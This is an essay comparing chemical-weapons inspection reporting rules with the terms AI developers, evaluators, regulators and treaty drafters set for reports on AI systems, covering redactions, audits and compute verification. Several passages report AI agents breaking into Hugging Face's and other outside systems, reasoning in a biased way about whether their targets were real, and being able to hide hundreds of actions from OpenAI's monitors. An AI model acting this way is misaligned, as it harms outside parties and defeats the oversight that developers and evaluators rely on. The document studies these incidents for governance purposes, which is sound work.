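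A writer for Antiwar.com complained in *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) that the investigation ignored the substance of the leaks. This is partly a complaint about the procedure itself, which is meant to determine whether someone disclosed information without permission, even if the information was accurate. But the OPCW's report went beyond that question. It dismissed the assessment as the product of incomplete information without discussing the engineering, so readers learned little about whether Inspector A was right about the cylinders. Other critics proposed a better way to find out in *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*. They suggested that an independent panel examine the cylinders, which were in Syrian custody, and try to reproduce the engineering results.

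Appointing Melono to lead the investigation followed the policy, which makes the Director-General responsible for such inquiries and lets him delegate them to a senior staff member. The outside investigators made the inquiry more credible, but it was still awkward for the OPCW's leadership to judge people who had accused the organisation of getting a major finding wrong. On a routine industry inspection, a dissenting inspector may be able to attach a differing observation to the report, which gives them less reason to take the disagreement outside the organisation.

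The Confidentiality Commission was not involved. Under the policy, a dissatisfied state has the right to go to the Commission if it requested the investigation, but the Director-General had opened this one himself. The Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, in its *Note Verbal* (2020), instead sent the Secretariat a list of questions and asked it to publish them. The inspectors could not have gone to the Commission on their own, and it would not have ruled on the cylinders anyway.

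Both men had left the OPCW by the time the investigation began, so only the sanctions for former staff were available. The OPCW's report does not mention any sanctions. In it, the OPCW promises compulsory confidentiality training, yearly declarations by staff that they understand their duties, and a review of the rules.

For a chemical company, the most discouraging part is that the investigators could not establish who gave the document to the website, even with about seven months, dozens of witnesses and a USB drive to examine. If a company's plan reached a rival, investigators might show that an inspector had been careless but not who passed the plan on. The Director-General could then discipline the inspector but might be unable to waive immunity for the leak, because that requires proof of who was responsible.

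## What AI developers would demand before accepting a report on their systems

AI developers, like chemical companies, worry that an inspector who learns a secret could take it to a competitor, and that investigators might never be able to prove it. No international body seems to inspect AI companies yet. The best evidence of what developers would demand of such a body's reports is the terms they have negotiated with the outside evaluators who already test their models and examine their safety practices, mostly by voluntary agreement.

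Judging by those terms, a developer would want to correct errors in the report, remove trade secrets and security weaknesses from it, control who reads it, and publish a reply. Evaluators accept parts of each demand. The two sides mostly argue about who decides what stays in the text.

### Who could change the text in recent reviews

Many of the published terms come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models. In August 2025 it published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 after the company had reviewed the text. Replying to a reader online, Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that METR had already said so in a note in the report.

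When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text (METR, 2026). The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone, and METR says OpenAI did so. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

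Other reviews gave the developer a right to redact instead of a right to approve. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to find wording that would mark each redaction, and METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what was marked.

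A developer can also shape a report before anyone drafts it. As Redwood Research explains, OpenAI set the dates that the Hugging Face investigation covered. The agreement listed seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, and ruled out others, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. An OPCW team gets its mandate from the Director-General, not from the plant it visits. Anthropic offered METR broader terms for investigating four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets its employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it.

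In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised deeper review by embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October.

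Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

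Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff take part, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Yet when METR published a study on 5 November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it reported that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The study may have started under an earlier agreement, but that right is much broader than the one Punto Informatico describes, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public.

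On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

| Review | What the developer could do to the text | What readers learned about it |
|---|---|---|
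| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed it before publication | A note mentioned the review, and METR later listed the redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it and could block some conclusions | METR disclosed both powers |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information | METR marked the important redactions |
| Study of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | METR disclosed that the redactions were extensive and described the important ones |

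### Correcting errors

An evaluator can easily misread a company after a few days inside it. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood first thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and substantially revised their report after OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 from a broader search. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that they did not catch for some time.

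A developer could reasonably insist on checking a draft written in these conditions, since its engineers would spot many mistakes immediately. It could also lose customers and investors over a false claim that its model is dangerous.

Evaluators generally accept fact-checking by developers but don't want to let developers approve the conclusions. METR tried to keep the two separate in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with several companies. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, "as a notice rather than a request for approval", and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

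A developer's feedback can lead to more than factual corrections. After feedback from OpenAI, METR and Redwood corrected the Hugging Face report, but they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stands by its substantive claims, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

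The closest OPCW rule is the debriefing, where the host can point out mistakes but the inspectors keep control of the text. METR's one-week draft works similarly. The OPCW's 24-hour limit would be too short for AI inspections. A plant manager can check a table of production figures in an evening, but METR and Redwood's AI agents alone produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

### Removing trade secrets

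A developer's most valuable secrets include a model's architecture (its internal design), the methods and data used to train it, and any trick that produces the same performance with less computing power. A rival might learn that a trick works from only a few sentences. Copying a chemical process usually also takes equipment and practice, so an AI developer has some reason to ask for stricter protection than a chemical company gets.

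But an evaluator may need those same facts. A person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, progress could outpace efforts to make them safe, and the evidence of a speed-up lies in the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

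According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also said it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This redaction is a serious loss for readers because METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have interpreted it differently could not examine it.

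METR handles such redactions by disclosing them. It kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know on which points they still have to trust METR.

When a developer limits how much a report can quote, paraphrase can sometimes preserve the evidence. METR and Redwood's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Readers can therefore follow the argument and see which words are the agents' own. Similarly, under the OPCW's confidentiality annex, the Secretariat must put sensitive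 information into less sensitive forms before circulating it more widely.

An evaluator can also vouch for redactions in a document written by the developer. Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own models, and METR (2025) saw the redacted and unredacted drafts of the first one. For a later report, from February 2026, METR saw five passages that were left out of the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises the redactions as well as Anthropic's argument. This is a stronger check than a note by the developer, who is unlikely to disclose that a missing passage weakened its case.

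It works only if the evaluator sees the secret. According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic's staff can share almost everything with METR except user data, legal information and details of model architecture. The West German trial inspectors also had to work without the plant's reaction conditions, but they could check its output with a mass balance. AI evaluators have no equally dependable indirect way to find out why a model behaved badly, which may be why METR is asking for more access. METR's proposals include letting outside experts run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

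The OPCW's relevance rule would give a developer less control over a report than it has now, because the rule lets the inspected state classify a relevant fact but not remove it. For AI, that would mean a full report containing the training details that matter to a finding, and a public version without them. In response, a developer would probably try harder to limit inspectors' access.

### Removing security weaknesses

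Keeping security weaknesses out of a public report is easier to justify, because publishing them could cause harm unrelated to competition. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers found several flaws, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If they had published full instructions for exploiting the flaws before OpenAI could fix them, an attacker or a badly behaved AI agent with internet access might have used those instructions.

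OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected greater transparency in future.

Secrecy about a flaw also protects the developer from embarrassment. A hole in the monitoring system is dangerous if attackers learn about it, but it is also evidence that the developer was not watching its agents as well as it thought. An evaluator would want to report that lapse without helping attackers. The October summary did this reasonably well by disclosing that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitors, which showed how serious the flaw was but not how to exploit it.

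A security flaw also matters much less once it is repaired, whereas a trade secret may stay valuable for years. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they noted that they had not verified this. A sensible bargain would let the developer delay publication of the technical details until someone independent has checked the fix, or longer if similar systems elsewhere are still exposed.

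The OPCW has no rule for this problem. The closest it has are the power to give information a high secrecy level and the practice of following up open issues at a later inspection. A secrecy level need not have an end date, so a developer with its government's support could keep a flaw secret long after it was fixed. An AI inspectorate would do better to set an automatic end date and require reasons for extending it.

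### Choosing the readers

Even a developer that trusts METR may not trust everyone who might read METR's full findings. Reuters reported that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The protections under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. During the monitoring pilot, the two researchers had escorts and used OpenAI-issued computers that never left the building. The numbered notebooks in the French chemical trial served much the same purpose.

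An international inspectorate would add to this worry, because governments with AI companies of their own might read its reports. A developer would probably ask for a named list of readers, a ban on inspectors joining a competitor for some years, and a right to reject inspectors who used to work for one. It might also demand that the full report never leave its premises.

Evaluators already accept a lot of secrecy. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", compared with the OPCW's three levels above unclassified. In writing about its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR also said it was very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks of sensitive intellectual property. Evaluators could not easily accept a developer choosing the readers so narrowly that nobody independent can act on the findings.

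Under the OPCW's rules, a company cannot do that, because the final report always goes to the Director-General. The monitoring pilot had no equivalent rule. OpenAI got the 61-page report, and no outside authority appears to have been entitled to a copy. The agreement also limited what the evaluators could tell anyone else about their findings.

The OPCW's advance notice of staff access and lasting duty of secrecy would meet some of a developer's other demands, though a state cannot remove an inspector at the last minute. AI developers now have much more say over who inspects them, since they choose their evaluators. Experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about the evaluators' independence.

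### Publishing a reply

A developer can already answer a report it disagrees with in a blog post, but it would want to see the text early enough to answer on the day it is published, before journalists have written their stories. It might also want its answer attached to the report.

This would also help readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Because Anthropic's own report is public, readers can compare the two and see that they disagree about the threshold, not the overall danger. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the outside investigation. METR had not seen that report before publication or checked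 its claims, though readers could easily have assumed it had.

A quick reply can also be wrong. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, the company concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and ignored considerable evidence that the systems were real. It published a correction, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. A reply attached to a report should be dated and open to updates so that the developer can correct early mistakes.

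Evaluators would also have reason to be cautious, because a developer could redact the data behind an unfavourable finding and then claim that the data support the opposite conclusion. The evaluator could not respond without revealing what it had promised to keep secret. A fair rule would either stop the developer from publicly relying on evidence that the evaluator may not discuss, or release the evaluator from secrecy on that point.

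The OPCW's annexed comment is close to what developers would want, but only the government can submit it and the public normally doesn't see it. Developers used to speaking for themselves would probably find both limits hard to accept.

### What audit laws let developers remove

So far the developers have agreed to most of these reviews voluntarily, so they can refuse a review if they dislike its terms. But Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

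The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act, as Latham & Watkins explain. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. DLA Piper (2026) lists the permitted grounds for redaction:

- the developer's trade secrets;
- its cybersecurity;
- public safety;
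- US national security;
- compliance with federal or state law.

The list does not include embarrassment or the broad category of "non-public information" that appears in some of METR's agreements. The developer must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A developer could use that exception to say very little, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

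Developers make the redactions themselves, so here the law is closer to their position than to the OPCW's. It does restrict some misuse. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, and may face civil penalties for prohibited misleading statements. If a dispute reached court, a judge could presumably compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

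The act also lets the developer pay the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Voluntary agreements have handled money unevenly. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. Whether such a partnership counts as a "financial interest" could matter a great deal in Illinois.

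California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither state's frontier law has a comparable requirement for independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers there still largely decide for themselves whether an outsider writes a report on their systems.

Some researchers want audits to go much further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of safety and security practices. According to The Decoder, level 1 roughly matched the limited testing and restricted access of early 2026, while level 4 would provide "treaty-grade" assurance. METR's later work inside Anthropic shows that deeper access is possible, but also that access alone does not produce a report outsiders can check, since the company could still redact most of the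 best evidence.

The Illinois act leaves this problem partly unsolved even for officials. DLA Piper and McDermott say that the state's attorney general and emergency management agency receive the redacted report. Cooley (2026) says only that the developer must give them "the audit report", which could mean the full text. If DLA Piper and McDermott are right, the developer can keep its trade secrets from the officials who enforce the law, at least until they find a legal way to demand the unredacted copy.

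## What governments would demand of a report on an AI system

Illinois officials may never see the trade secrets of the developers they regulate. A foreign government would have an even weaker claim to them, but an AI treaty would be of little use to that government if it could not tell whether other countries were complying. A country with its own AI companies would host inspections of its developers and also read the reports on inspections of a rival country's developers.

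No treaty yet sends inspectors to AI developers, so the evidence about what governments would want comes from researchers' proposals, the European Union's AI law, and the behaviour of states under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many of the proposals concern limits on training, in which a developer builds a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an example treaty centred on such a limit.

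Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of that work describes the ideal as proof that one side is following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay secure. Governments would disagree about which secrets are most important.

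### What a host would want to keep out

The OPCW lets an inspected state set the secrecy level of anything based on the state's own information, and a state hosting an AI inspection would want at least that power. It would probably classify AI reports at a higher level than chemical ones. A pesticide plant's output has little effect on the balance of power between states, but a government may regard its AI developers' lead as a national asset. Even a routine figure, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, could help a rival government estimate that lead.

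Some facts are more sensitive than others. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between declarations of who owns large clusters of AI chips and declarations of what those chips do. The second kind would include a developer's code, data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The first kind is less useful to a competitor. An enemy could use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A host could therefore be fairly open about where its chips are and much more guarded about what they do.

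The host would also want military and security details removed. A data centre might process classified intelligence, and inspectors could need to check records of that work. Baker and colleagues suggest storing such records for only a few days, or letting the data's owners keep them and produce them on request. But one of the rules they consider would restrict powerful models specialised for military purposes. Inspectors would need the military details to check compliance with such a rule, so a host that could remove them could exempt itself from the treaty.

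Governments would also care about how a report assigned blame. A company might break the limit without its government's knowledge, and a careless sentence could make this look like state policy. Baker and colleagues suggest using the government's own conduct as evidence. If it detects and reports a violation on its territory, it was probably not complicit, but its silence would be evidence against it. A host government that raised the problem first would want the report to record that.

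### What a reader would want to see

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write that inspectors at a data centre could match the chips' identifiers with a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, work out the site's total computing power and look for signs of tampering. At a developer's offices, inspectors could review code, check that the company had properly tested its models, and interview key staff. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a cheating host could doctor the logs or conceal code. Governments would therefore want the report to list the checks the inspectors made, much as the OPCW's form lists the records its inspectors reviewed.

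A government could also compare the report with its own information, but only if the report contains details to compare. Wasil and colleagues list methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, including satellite images, customs data on chips, financial intelligence and estimates of a site's power consumption. Power use gives only a rough idea of how much computing took place, so it might reveal only large violations.

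An accurate report on one training run would leave out the rest of the country's computing. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses comply and checking for undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A government reading the report would want to know what the other chips in the building were doing during the run. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier study by two of its researchers adds that governments would need to know what the resulting models can do.

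Governments would also care who writes the findings. A host may trust a third party more than a rival's officials, who might try to steal information or tamper with equipment. But a third party could take longer to set up, and it would lack the intelligence services of a major state. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The OPCW is a third party, which suits the host. A suspicious government reading the report would probably accept a similar body only if it could add its own intelligence.

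### The same government in both roles

The United States and China, which *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) calls the world's two leading AI powers, would each host inspections and read reports on the other. Most rules that would help either government when it is inspected would put it at a disadvantage when it reads the other's report.

| Rule | Benefit to a government as host | Cost to it as reader |
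|---|---|---|
| The inspected state sets the secrecy level | It can have its developers' figures handled as strictly as it likes | Its rival can mark every report at the highest level |
| The inspected state may remove military detail | Its defence projects stay out of the report | Its rival can describe a forbidden training run as a defence project |
| The inspected state can stop other governments reading the full report | Fewer foreign officials learn its developers' secrets | It has to rely on summaries of its rival's inspections |
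| The report gives only a yes or no | Nobody learns how efficient its developers are | It cannot see how close its rival came to the limit |
| The inspected state has a month to comment | It has time to correct a mistake | Its rival has time to finish a run before anyone acts |

A government with good satellites and spies can learn some of what a report leaves out, so it may prefer secrecy both when it is inspected and when it reads reports on others. A country with neither has more reason to want full reports, especially if it has no leading developers to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a country might trust the United States to check on China, and China to check on the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. That safeguard would fail if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations.

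*Governing dual-use technologies* points out that a government's willingness to accept intrusive checks also depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. A government frightened of the technology might let reports reveal more about its own systems so that it could learn more about other countries' systems. One that mainly feared losing its lead would protect its own secrets, even if it learned less about others.

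Secrecy could also depend on the level of doubt. Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses to ambiguous findings, each more severe than the last:

- The inspectors ask the host for clarification.
- They investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely.
- With the host's cooperation, their tests give out more information, and more people may examine its declarations directly.
- In extreme cases they demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigate.
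- The other parties to the agreement impose part of a penalty.

The OPCW process also begins with clarification, but unresolved doubts then go to the Executive Council, a political body. Releasing more evidence as suspicion grew would suit both roles better than a fixed level of secrecy. An honest host would seldom have to reveal much, and readers would learn the most when they had the most reason to worry. But the host would have to cooperate with the extra tests. Wasil and colleagues leave the question of how to handle disputes over non-compliance to future research.

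### What the European Union asks developers

The EU's AI Act already gives a public authority some of the powers a reader of such a report would want it to have, although the act regulates companies instead of inspecting states. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Later that month it sent developers its first formal requests for information.

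The European Commission made two kinds of request, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that the replies from more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, and that some of the companies are Chinese. The Commission did not initially name any recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them.

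A request does not mean that the company has broken the law, but the Commission can fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for failing to reply or giving a misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

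Under the act, sensitive material goes to a narrow audience under confidentiality, businesses that build on a model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content (Margoni and King, 2026). Article 78 protects trade secrets, within the limits that EU trade secret law sets for lawful disclosure and the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the act's explanatory text, lists national security, classified information and the effective implementation of the act among the interests that officials should protect, so they have to weigh secrecy against enforcement.

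A critic writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) doubts that regulators can do this fairly. The critic argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act holds them to a test of strict necessity that the act does not define, while a company can often obstruct them just by claiming confidentiality. A state inspected by the OPCW can also claim secrecy without proving harm, but it cannot keep a relevant fact out of the findings. If the critic is right, a European regulator may not get such a fact at all.

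Even a willing company needs to know who will receive its secrets. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the Commission had not decided whether its AI Office, another department or the EU's cybersecurity agency would use it. The Commission's spokesman gave no specifics when asked how it would keep the access secure. A host government would want a list of named recipients before any inspection began.

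The EU is a poor guide to what the US or China would accept from a treaty. The Decoder writes that Europe has no frontier AI companies, so the EU would mostly read reports on other countries' systems, and would gain from openness while losing little. The EU also sends its requests directly to the company, so an American official who wanted to keep a fact from the EU would have to persuade the company or the Commission.

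### One finding written three ways

Suppose a treaty limited each training run to 10^26 operations, meaning a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25. Inspectors visit a developer that used 20,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, but the run achieved only 40 per cent of that speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is:

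20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 operations

The run used about 41 per cent of the permitted amount. The inspectors could report this figure, a range, or only that the run was below the limit.

| Entry in the report | What a competitor would learn | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| "20,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second, 40 per cent utilisation, 60 days: 4.1 × 10^25 operations" | The size of the cluster, the length and likely cost of the run, and the developer's efficiency | The arithmetic, and the number of chips against trade and power data |
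| "10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations" | The rough scale of the run | Whether its own estimate falls within the range |
| "Below the limit" | Almost nothing | Nothing, unless it can check the inspectors' method |

With the full figures, a competitor could work out that the run took 28.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $58 million at $2 an hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for a common AI chip. If the competitor had needed twice as many operations to build an equally good model, it would also learn that a more efficient method existed and might start looking for it.

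Another government could use the same figures to check the report. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew one kilowatt, the run would have needed about 20 megawatts. A satellite or grid estimate of 60 megawatts would suggest the site had many more chips than the report mentioned, or was also using power for something else.

The inspectors could omit the utilisation, one of the most revealing figures, without weakening the finding much. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, 20,000 chips running for 60 days would perform only about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The chips would have to exceed 96 per cent utilisation for two months to break the limit, which no large training run is likely to sustain. The mass balance in the West German trial protected the plant's secrets in a similar way.

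The range in the second entry spans a factor of five, as does the OPCW's band of 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A competitor that already knew the number of chips and the length of the run could conclude only that utilisation was between about 10 and 48 per cent. A reader could still see that the run had used no more than half the permitted amount. But the choice of bands matters, because a band from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 would include both a run at 55 per cent of the limit and one at 99 per cent, and a small measuring error could hide a violation in the second case.

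Reporting only "below the limit" protects the developer best. Baker and colleagues suggest that tests could give only a yes or no, because any further output might leak information. They also describe how the other side could trust that answer without seeing the number behind it. Both sides would examine the test program in advance, special hardware would run it on the developer's confidential data, and a digital signature would show that the approved program had produced the result.

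Such a system isn't ready to support a treaty. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break the current hardware protections. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that is not yet feasible. Early reports would then depend on people with extensive access, so hosts would worry more about the wording.

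A bare yes or no could also hide a breach of the limit. Suppose the developer trained one model in three stages, each the size of the run in the example, and declared them as separate runs. Together they would use about 1.24 × 10^26 operations, which is over the limit, but each would be reported as "below the limit". Exact figures would reveal the breach to anyone who knew the runs belonged together. If the reports gave ranges instead, the three would add up to between 3 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, which would at least justify a question. The treaty would also have to define when several runs count as one.

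A government would prefer the third entry as a host and the first as a reader. It could probably accept the range most easily in both roles, provided that the inspectorate kept the full figures and could check them if doubts arose.

### Where chemical plants are a poor guide

The example concerns a quantity, which suits chemical-style reporting, but other findings about AI would be harder to write. For example, an inspector might write that a developer had "generated most of its training data with an older model and discarded every answer that a second model marked wrong". If the method was new, that sentence would reveal the developer's secret. Paraphrasing it would not help, because a rival could still learn the method, and removing it would leave other governments without the finding.

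The best way to protect a secret is to keep inspectors from learning it unless they need to. Wasil and colleagues propose giving them enough access to confirm that nobody is carrying out a forbidden training run, but not enough to see exactly what the computers are doing. A test could also show which part of a declaration needs attention without revealing its contents. Baker and colleagues suggest letting a developer's own staff check the declarations about their work on a computer whose screen is hidden from both the company's and the inspectors' representatives. An engineer who spotted a false statement could then report it, and the inspectors would not have to read the rest.

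AI agents might do some of the inspecting, because an agent's memory, unlike a human inspector's, can be wiped afterwards. But agents may not yet be reliable enough, as METR and Redwood found in the Hugging Face investigation. Limited access also works badly if a treaty bans a particular training method, because reporting a breach would reveal that the developer had used that method. Citing only the rule's number would not hide this, because anyone who read the treaty would know which method the rule bans.

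Coded names would also offer AI developers less protection, because few companies can train the most powerful models, whereas the OPCW can hide one organic chemicals plant among thousands. An entry about "Developer C" that mentioned 20,000 chips and a 60-day training run would identify the company to people who follow the industry. Yearly totals could also cast suspicion on developers that had done nothing wrong. If the totals showed six developers inspected and a problem at one, the other five would come under suspicion as well.

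This is a reason to protect the contents of the report instead of relying on anonymity. Giving the number of operations as a range reveals little, even if everyone knows whose run it was. With so few developers, inspectors could visit all of them regularly, whereas the OPCW inspects only a small sample of organic chemicals plants each year. A government could then hardly complain that the inspectors had singled out its companies.

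A more serious difficulty is that the report could be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the developer in the example kept its 20,000 chips running at the same speed after day 60. It would reach the limit on day 145. If an inspection ended on day 120, the inspectors would correctly record 8.3 × 10^25 operations. On the OPCW's timetable, the final report and the host's comments might not reach the head of the inspectorate until day 150, when the total would be about 1.04 × 10^26 and the developer would have broken the treaty. A developer could also retrain a model or change its safeguards during those 30 days, so that the report described a version no longer in use.

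Chemical plants can change quickly too, and the negotiators still accepted a 30-day process, partly because the preliminary findings are ready within a day. An AI treaty could keep the month for comments but require the inspectors to calculate, before they leave, when a run still under way would reach the limit. The developer would have to stop the run by that date or let the inspectors return.

More frequent checks would help too. Baker and colleagues note that developers could submit declarations every few months or every few days, with costs rising roughly in proportion. To show which version the inspectors had examined, the report could include a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code computed from its files that would almost certainly change if the files changed. The hash would not reveal the model itself. If the host commented that the developer had since replaced a faulty version,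 it could give the new version's hash, but other governments would have no reason to treat the repair as verified until inspectors had tested the new version.
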